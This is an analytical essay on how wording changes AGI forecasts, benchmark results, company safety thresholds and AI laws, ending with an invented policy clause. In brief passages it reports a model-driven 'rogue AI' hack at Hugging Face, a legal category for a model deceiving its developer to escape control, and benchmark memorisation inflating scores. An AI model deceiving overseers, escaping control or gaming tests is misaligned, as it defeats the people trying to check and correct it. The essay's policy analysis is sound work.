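Respondents were randomly assigned a question, so the gap is unlikely to come from one group being more optimistic than the other. One plausible cause is that the occupations group first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job will probably give a later date than someone who has thought about "tasks" in the abstract. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, but licensing and customers' preferences may be harder to ignore when thinking about a surgeon.

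The wording also affects how much researchers seem to have changed their minds. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. Respondents who estimated the probability for a given year also gave later forecasts than those who named the year for a given probability.

AI Impacts kept its definitions the same from one survey to the next, so edited wording can't explain the change in forecasts, but respondents may have read the same words differently. A researcher who had spent a year with ChatGPT may have had a different idea of what "every task" includes. If a survey records only dates, there is no way to tell whether respondents reinterpreted the definition or changed their views about the speed of progress. The 2023 answers are also three years old, so they are now better evidence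 about the effect of wording than about when either event will happen.

### Metaculus's "weakly general" AI

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids some of this trouble by attaching detailed conditions to its questions. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date on which somebody would announce a single system able to meet four of them:

| Condition | Problem with settling it |
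|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | The contest last ran in 2019 and never awarded the medal |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense shows what a pronoun refers to | Little, since language models now find these easy |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college admissions test, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Developers rarely disclose their data, and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten exams |
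| Learn the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | A developer has little reason to try it |

The four conditions were sensible choices in 2020. They covered conversation, common sense, mathematics and learning from experience, and no system could do all four. But a system has to meet every condition, so the answer to the question is the date when the last one is met. If models met three conditions in 2020, 2023 and 2025 and nobody ever ran the last test, the question would never settle, however capable the models became. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of being settled by a given year, the chance of all four being settled by then would be about 66%.

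The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick argued in February 2026 that models had already met three of the conditions and that only the Atari game remained, as Blockchain News reported. That is a reasonable view of what models can do, but a strict reader could dispute two of the three. A model can now fail the SAT condition because its training data included too many SAT exams. The Turing test condition's wording, "of the type that would win", doesn't require an actual medal, so the 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a person might count, but the question's hosts would have to decide whether five minutes of conversation is enough. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, did depend on an actual medal. Its few forecasters had a median date of July 2031, although the contest had stopped running, and Metaculus eventually resolved the question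 as "Ambiguous".

A companion question is about the first "general" AI system, without "weakly". It requires a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose the machine, as well as expert knowledge, programming and the assembly of a complicated model car. *When will the first general AI system*, a copy of the question on another site, lists three ways to settle it: a demonstration, a confident and credible statement from the developer that a system meets the criteria, or a vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The last two make it possible to settle the question without running a test that nobody cares about any more. They also make the date depend on what a company chooses to say. Greg Brockman's remark about the "AGI era" would not be enough, because he didn't say that Astra met the criteria.

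Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026, when Metaculus listed the last medians below.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | Not available |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between October 2025 and June 2026, AI models improved quickly, but forecasters moved their date for weakly general AI eight months later. Part of this shift may be routine, since each month without an answer rules out an early date. The shift would also make sense if forecasters were increasingly predicting when somebody would test an AI on *Montezuma's Revenge* and how Metaculus would interpret the rules. The date for general AI moved more than two and a half years earlier between October 2025 and the second half of 2026. Each date is a forecast of when a particular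 list of conditions will be met, and not all the forecasters are experts, so a journalist who quotes either date as "when experts expect AGI" is describing it inaccurately.

### Kurzweil and Kapor's bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) is $20,000, which goes to the winner's charity.

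Turing left the details of his game open, so the two men had to supply them. Kurzweil (2002) set out the procedure in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each interview the machine and three people by text, spending two hours with each. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the people. This test is far harder than the five-minute conversations in the 2025 experiment, so that experiment didn't settle the bet, which is still open.

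The most likely dispute is about models that could pass the test but would not pretend to be human. A commenter on *AGI When?*, a question on a prediction market, argues that nobody will train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, so under the bet's literal terms Kurzweil should lose. This claim is too strong, because in 2025 a prompt was enough to make GPT-4.5 pass for a person, at least briefly. But a model trained to be honest might well admit to being an AI during two hours of hostile questions. Kapor would then win because of a choice about how AI should behave, though he had argued that machines wouldn't be able to impersonate people. The commenter also suggests that one of the men might concede before any test takes place.

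Forecasters predicting the winner of Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor also have to predict how the bet will be settled. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves only when the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, announces the winner. In July 2025, it gave Kurzweil a 60% chance. Three months later, forecasters gave 85% to *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question on whether an AI will pass the test under the bet's rules. The difference in wording can't be assumed to explain the whole 25-point gap, because the forecasters and dates also differed. But the two questions could resolve differently if Kapor conceded without a test, since the foundation could then announce that Kurzweil had won even though no AI had passed.

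### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, the sceptic who doubted that Astra was AGI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a customer who can't program. At the top of the list are writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

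Brundage can miss two tasks, so one badly chosen task can't prevent a positive result by itself, as it can on Metaculus. The judges may also count a task as done if AI could do it at modest cost, for instance with $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work, even if no one has tried. That removes the *Montezuma's Revenge* problem, but the judges have to decide what somebody *could* have done, as well as what makes a book "Pulitzer-caliber". Marcus and Brundage gave them broad discretion and as many months as they need.

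Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which makes sense only if he was more than about 91% confident of winning. But in January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Even if AI can do all six of the easier tasks, it must also do two of the four hardest for him to win.

Marcus and Brundage have already changed the terms a little, and they record the changes openly. They added that the biographies and obituaries in one task must match those in The New York Times in length and quality. The mathematics task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they limited it to proofs that build on results already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or that someone could connect to those libraries with limited extra reading. An AI system must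 get 20 out of 20 papers right. The revised test is much better because someone could run it, but the amount of extra reading was still "TBA".

In September 2026, 11 weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He is one of the two people betting, and the judges have not ruled. A model that can write millions of lines of computer-checked mathematics has clearly made progress on the last task, though that task requires translating other people's proofs, which is different work. Whether the proof also counts as a "Nobel-caliber" discovery is a question neither man could easily have foreseen in 2024. The answer depends on whether mathematics counts as a science under the bet, and on how much guidance from Levent Alpöge is compatible with "little or no human involvement".

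Forecasters can find even their own questions ambiguous when they come to score them. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster who had made ten predictions about AI for that year scored them in August and found one more ambiguous than she had assumed. Fable and Sol, two of the AI models whose abilities she was trying to predict, helped her with the scoring.

Better forecasters can show how much an unclear question affects the answer, though they can't make the question clear. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and complains that prediction markets are constantly "gaming resolution criteria". Since AI forecasters cost little to run, anyone could ask them when AGI will arrive under five different definitions and compare the answers. If the answers differed by decades, as they did for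 the two wordings in the AI Impacts survey, a single date would be of little use.

### When a benchmark stops working

Forecasters can avoid words like "general" by predicting a benchmark score. But *Interpreting ECI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A benchmark will therefore usually saturate before a five-year forecast based on it comes due. Companies' tests for automated AI research have also saturated.

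SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of AI programming. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a set of 500 real problems from open-source software. A model gets a description of the problem and the existing code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company would stop reporting scores on it.

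The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like slow progress. OpenAI had experienced engineers check 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. If no correct fix could pass any of the roughly 82 flawed problems, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. Much of the apparent slowdown could therefore have come from flaws in the benchmark.

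Memorization, by contrast, raised scores. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, because this public material was in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included information from the release notes of a later version of the software about a parameter that the hidden tests required. Someone who bet on a score of 90% could have won because models remembered the answers.

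OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew that advice too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the broken tests were too strict, and others were so loose that an incomplete fix could pass, so simply adding or subtracting points can't correct the scores.

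A single trend line drawn through scores from both benchmarks is meaningless. The leading score rose by about one percentage point a month on the old test and about seven a month on the new one, but that doesn't mean AI progress became seven times faster. Scores change fastest when the best models are near the middle of a test's range and slowest when they are near the top. Switching from 81% on one test to 23% on another could even make it look as if models had got worse.

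Scores from different dates may not be comparable, even when the test keeps its name. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and reports that it significantly upgraded its scaffold, or harness, in February 2026. A model tested after the upgrade may score higher than one tested before it partly because it had better tools.

### Joining old and new tests on one scale

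The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to measure progress across such breaks. As of June 2026, it combined scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is

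1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, and about 35 on WeirdML, which has a shallow one. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from published scores, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

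In an invented example of how this joins two tests, both have a slope of 0.1, but the old test has a difficulty of 130 and the new one 155.

| Model | Capability | Expected score, old test | Expected score, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 130 | 50% | 8% |
| Middle | 150 | 88% | 38% |
| Late | 170 | 98% | 82% |

The early and late models are equally far from the middle one. On the old test, though, the score rises 38 points from the early model to the middle one and only ten from the middle one to the late one, so progress seems to have nearly stopped. The index can correct this because some models were run on both tests. Even if the early model was run only on the old test and the late model only on the new one, Epoch can work out how much harder the new test is and place both models on the same scale, as long as enough models in between were run on both tests.

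*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method and proposes using it to forecast capabilities and to detect a sudden acceleration, such as one that automated AI research might cause. The method is much better suited to this than any single benchmark. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so scores near zero or near full marks don't count towards inclusion.

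Faults in the underlying benchmarks still affect the index. A model that has memorized a benchmark's answers looks more capable, and statistics can't easily distinguish memorization from a real improvement in capability. Combining 41 tests reduces the effect of one bad test, but not of a fault that many of them share, such as using public problems that developers have trained on.

A single scale also assumes that what is hard for one system is hard for all. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, objects that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so it is doubtful that people and AI belong on the same scale. It tries using four separate skills instead. The objection matters more for predicting when AI will reach "human level" than for comparing language models with each other, because a model might be far above people on one skill and below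 them on another.

Forecasters who use the index still face the problem of changing definitions, though to a lesser degree. Epoch fits all the numbers together, so new results can change an old model's estimated capability, unless it is one of the two models that anchor the scale. A bet on when a model will reach 200 should name the version of the index that settles it. No point on the scale is marked "can do a researcher's job", so even if a forecast of 200 were correct, people would still argue about what a model with that score can do.

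## Whether a commitment can survive a change in its definition

When somebody rewords a forecasting question, a forecaster may lose a bet. When a company rewords a safety threshold, other people may lose a protection they were counting on, and they usually have no say in the change. A sceptic might therefore argue that such thresholds were never worth much:

1. A promise to act when a model reaches a threshold binds its author only if the threshold keeps its meaning.
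2. The author pays most of the cost when a model reaches the threshold.
3. As models get closer, the author learns more about whether the threshold is a good one, but also has more to gain from loosening it.
4. Outsiders can't tell whether better information or stronger pressure caused a change.
5. Therefore, a threshold that its author can redefine gives outsiders little assurance.

The Federation of American Scientists made a related complaint in *Scaling AI Safely* (2024). It judged Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies worth encouraging but underspecified and not cautious enough, and argued that private companies' unilateral commitments can't replace public policy.

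### Testing the premises

The premise that a promise binds only if its meaning stays fixed is too strong. People often change agreements without breaking them because both sides consent, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with their AGI clause. But a promiser normally can't release itself from a promise, and a company can change its safety policy without the agreement of anyone outside it. The premise should therefore be that a promise binds only if its author can't loosen it alone. Fixing the wording would not be enough anyway, since someone still has to decide how it applies to unforeseen cases.

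Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy in February 2026, gives a reason to doubt that the policy was a promise of this kind. Writing for himself, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. Careful readers therefore had some notice, though he accepts that Anthropic gave many people the impression of a firmer promise. This is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also supports much of the sceptic's conclusion, because outsiders can rely less on a plan that its author may revise than on a promise.

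Meeting a threshold usually burdens the company, though it can also help, for example by impressing investors. The size of the burden depends on what the company must then do. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would in practice have meant slowing down or pausing alone. Karnofsky recalls enormous pressure to find that models were still below those thresholds, or that safeguards were on track, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. He is defending a policy he helped write, but his account of the pressure is unflattering to his employer. If he is right, the more a company must do when its model crosses a threshold, the less outsiders can trust its finding that the model is still below it.

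The premise that information and pressure grow together is also broadly true, but they grow at different speeds. A company can learn about a threshold's faults at any time, but pressure is greatest just before a release. OpenAI rewrote its definition of Critical cyber capability 16 months before announcing that Astra had reached that level, while Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

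Outsiders can use this difference, so the weakest premise is that they can't tell the causes apart. In an invented example, companies loosen 200 thresholds, 100 because of better information and 100 because of pressure. Of the changes made under pressure, 60 come in the month before a release they affect, compared with only 15 of the others. Pressure explains 60 of the 75 last-minute changes, or 80%, but only 40 of the 125 earlier ones, or 32%. Timing doesn't prove why a company made a particular change, but outsiders can use it to identify which changes need more explanation.

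A company that knew this could loosen its thresholds earlier. It would then have to choose the new wording before it knew how its next model would score, which removes much of the temptation to fit the wording to the score.

Timing is less useful when the company keeps its evidence secret, as Anthropic did with most of the evidence METR found informative about the pace of the company's research. It is useless when staff apply the same words more leniently and nobody outside the company notices. The sceptic is close to right in both cases.

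### What costly compliance shows

Companies have sometimes made sacrifices to follow their policies, which counts against the sceptic's conclusion. OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026 and used more computing power for monitoring. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's policy led many departments to cooperate on blocking attempts to extract help with weapons, and that the company would not have achieved the same protection without something like it. The policy worked mainly by making the goal public and giving staff a reason to settle disputes about priorities, and it didn't need to be unbreakable to do this.

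The cost is evidence that a promise influenced a company only if the company spent more than it would have without the promise. This is hard to establish for Astra because OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face.

These burdens were also moderate. The higher thresholds in Anthropic's old policy would have required protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development, potentially for years. He doesn't believe such a policy would make any leading AI company slow down significantly by itself. OpenAI's delay of a few weeks doesn't contradict this. The sceptic's conclusion is therefore too strong for responses that take a company weeks of work, but it looks about right for those that could make it lose its place among the leaders.

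### Whether to honour a threshold that seems wrong

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a company should honour a threshold even if everybody there thinks the model that crossed it is harmless, "because that is what commitments are for". People in a rush to release a model will find reasons why the crossing shouldn't count, so a company that allows exceptions for good enough reasons will make too many. He would accept some real downsides from following rules that had come to seem foolish.

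He doesn't want the rules to be permanent, because a company that could never loosen a rule could never risk writing a strict one. But he thinks companies should need much better evidence to loosen a rule than they do now, especially when a release or similar event is pending.

Karnofsky wants outsiders to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening is bad. Rigid commitments can tie a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety. Staff then satisfy the letter of the rule, neglect more useful work and come to resent safety rules in general. He also thinks the old policy relied too heavily on a single line between safe and dangerous models. A company may spend a long time unable to show that the risk is low or to persuade anyone else that it is high. If it pauses alone during that time, he expects others to dismiss it as alarmist.

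They disagree mainly about where the burden of proof should lie. Karnofsky's standard would be better if outsiders could see all the evidence, but they often can't, and a presumption against last-minute loosening partly makes up for that. His warning about distorted judgement is still important. If a company must pause over a threshold that its staff think is pointless, they may argue that the model hasn't crossed it, which would make the test unreliable too.

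Mowshowitz no longer reads these policies literally. He expects a company to find a way around a threshold if a harmless model crosses it, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if the model is technically below. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made seemingly good decisions about releases, but he is relying on their judgement, which the thresholds were supposed to make less necessary.

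The two are closer on timing than they seem. Karnofsky wanted to revise the policy before a model made it necessary, because he thought a change at the last possible moment would send a worse signal. He began pushing for the revision in February 2025, a year before Anthropic published it. Outsiders saw only the result, which Anthropic published two weeks after its announcement about Opus 4.6. The timing would have looked less suspicious if Anthropic had published the proposal when work on it began.

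### Computing power as a trigger

Lawmakers can avoid relying on companies' descriptions by measuring the computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can change the threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning.

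A threshold set in training operations has a clear meaning, and a developer can usually work out before training whether a model will cross it. But the danger a given number of operations represents changes as methods improve. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train this year, and better methods cut that number to a third each year, as in Anthropic's example of how progress adds up.

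| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Above California's line? | Above the EU's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

Neither law's text has changed, but after three years a developer can build the same model without crossing either threshold. If developers triple the compute they use each year, many ordinary models will also cross both. Training compute also doesn't measure improvements made after training, such as the memory features that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

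Anthropic (2026) proposes duties for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial conditions would exempt small developers, which could include one with a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing needed for dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Such a threshold would bring back the problem of defining the capabilities.

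### Laws that enforce a company's own policy

Under SB 53, a developer above the law's computing threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety policy and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The policy must also describe how the developer revises it. Breaking the policy can lead to a civil penalty, so what was once a voluntary promise now has some legal force.

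The developer can still change the policy instead of breaking it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it can rely on the change immediately, and the law doesn't require anyone to approve the justification. The invented company, whose model completed 55 of the 100 tasks, could raise its bar from 50 to 70 on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change three weeks later. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the release, so an alert reader might notice the change sooner.

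The penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company this duty covers. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. And because the law holds companies to what they write, it gives them a reason to promise less. A promise to "consider outside input where appropriate", for example, is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to get an outside review before every release.

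Watchdogs can at least now point to specific commitments when they complain. In September 2026 the Midas Project said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including ones on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Later that month, California's Attorney General said that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

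SB 53's definitions can exclude events that worry people. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The law's text suggests this is because companies must report only four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A serious break-in can therefore fall outside all four. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the incident.

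California has a sensible procedure for updating some of its definitions. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to change which models and developers the law covers. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can check. Companies can comment but don't make the decision. The review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which needed attention after the hack.

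These details matter beyond California because New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that use safety policies and incident reports to oversee the most powerful models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

### A broad ban

A legislature can instead write the dangerous capabilities into law, in words broad enough that it won't have to revise them often. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed banning superintelligent AI, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

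Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the word "superintelligence" to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The word usually suggests a machine far beyond people. A separate part of the definition covers systems able to disempower humanity. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is close to what others call AGI, and some researchers think current models already qualify as AGI. Under this wording, a prosecutor could argue that current models are superintelligent.

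The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors had said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description the bill would outlaw systems already in use. People could argue about whether doubling the rate of progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but a system that automates research meets the definition at any speed.

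The bill's wording strongly supports this charge, but the drafting may not have been careless, because the sponsors may well want to cover current models. Sanders' announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. If the sponsors do want to cover current models, the bill is much more than a ban on future superintelligence, and voters should know that.

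Broad wording doesn't prevent drift either. If Congress passed the bill, regulators and courts would have to decide what "greatly" and "broad range" mean, perhaps while millions of people were using the products. They would have a strong reason to interpret the words narrowly, and defendants facing up to 20 years in prison would have an equally strong reason to argue for that. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, but Reason notes that the existing bill uses that term only once and never defines it.

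### Decisions by an outside body

Lawmakers could stop companies from deciding whether their own models meet a definition, instead of fixing the definition's wording. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement as too permissive and hard to measure. It proposes halting development when a model's 50% time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months, and having an independent body judge whether that has happened.

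That trigger would come earlier and sound more exact, but it would be hard to measure. To time an expert once on each of 100 two-month tasks, METR would need 200 months of work, or nearly 17 years for one person. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain, even at a far shorter horizon. An independent judge with an imprecise test would still have to use judgement, but would not share the company's interest in the result.

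Evaluators' independence is also hard to arrange. In its proposal, Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the most generous reviewers, and suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to companies. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the company's most capable models and be largely free to publish their criticism. Anthropic admits that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

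An outside opinion triggers action only if a rule gives it that effect. METR could publish its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold for AI research, but under Anthropic's policy the decision remained with Anthropic. One of the options in Anthropic's proposal would go further. If an independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, a government agency could seek fines or stop the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. The agency might have to go to court and might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of the risk. These limits would protect companies from abuse of the agency's power, but they would also make much more depend on the evaluator's judgement, and therefore on the choice of evaluator.

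### An example clause

Companies can make their own thresholds harder to loosen without waiting for any of this. The invented company could rewrite its rule as follows:

> 1. This policy uses the definition and the 100 tasks dated 1 January 2027. An outside evaluator keeps a copy of the tasks.
> 2. If a model completes 30 or more tasks, the company will announce the result within 14 days and begin preparing the safeguards in clause 3.
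> 3. If a model completes 50 or more tasks, the company will store it under its strictest security and obtain an outside review before release.
> 4. If the company changes this policy, it will publish the old and new wording side by side, with its reasons.
> 5. For a year after a change, the company will report every new model's results under both versions.
> 6. A change takes effect 180 days after publication, unless it only adds duties. This also applies to changes to this clause.

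Last year's model, which completed 35 tasks, would have triggered clause 2, so the company would have had a year to prepare before its new model scored 55. The company could still raise the threshold from 50 to 70, but the new model would remain covered for the next 180 days. If the company replaced the tasks, the public would see both scores, 55 and 42.

Tying a commitment to dated versions of its wording and test tasks also preserves the mistakes in them. Tests also become less useful over time, and models may train on tasks that the company publishes. The company can avoid publishing the tasks by leaving a copy with an outside evaluator, but it has to pay the evaluator, and the public has to trust the evaluator.

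Publishing the versions side by side takes almost no effort, but readers have to recognise which edits matter, and a phrase as short as "if we determine" can shift the burden of proof. If the company rewrites the whole document, as Anthropic did in February 2026, the comparison will be mostly crossed-out text. A comparison also can't show whether staff have begun to apply the same words differently.

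Reporting under both versions means testing every new model twice. This is worthwhile as long as both tests can still distinguish between models, but wasteful once models score close to full marks on the old one. The one-year limit reduces the extra testing.

The delay is the most burdensome part. If the old threshold was a mistake, the company must maintain unnecessary safeguards for six months while its rivals do not. It may also have to keep using an outdated test when a better one is ready. Mowshowitz would accept some of these burdens, whereas Karnofsky would worry about them. Companies might also promise less to begin with. Karnofsky says he would have proposed a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known how people would react to later changes.

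An earlier trigger will produce more false alarms. More than nine months after Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Opus 4, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk from weapons was high. An early trigger should therefore require only modest measures, such as an announcement and preparation. That also gives the company less reason to deny that a model has reached the trigger.

A company could ignore clause 6, and in most places nobody could stop it. In California, though, SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published policies, so a company that included the delay in its policy and then ignored it would probably break the law. The Attorney General would still have to sue, and the company might decide that an early release was worth a $1 million penalty.
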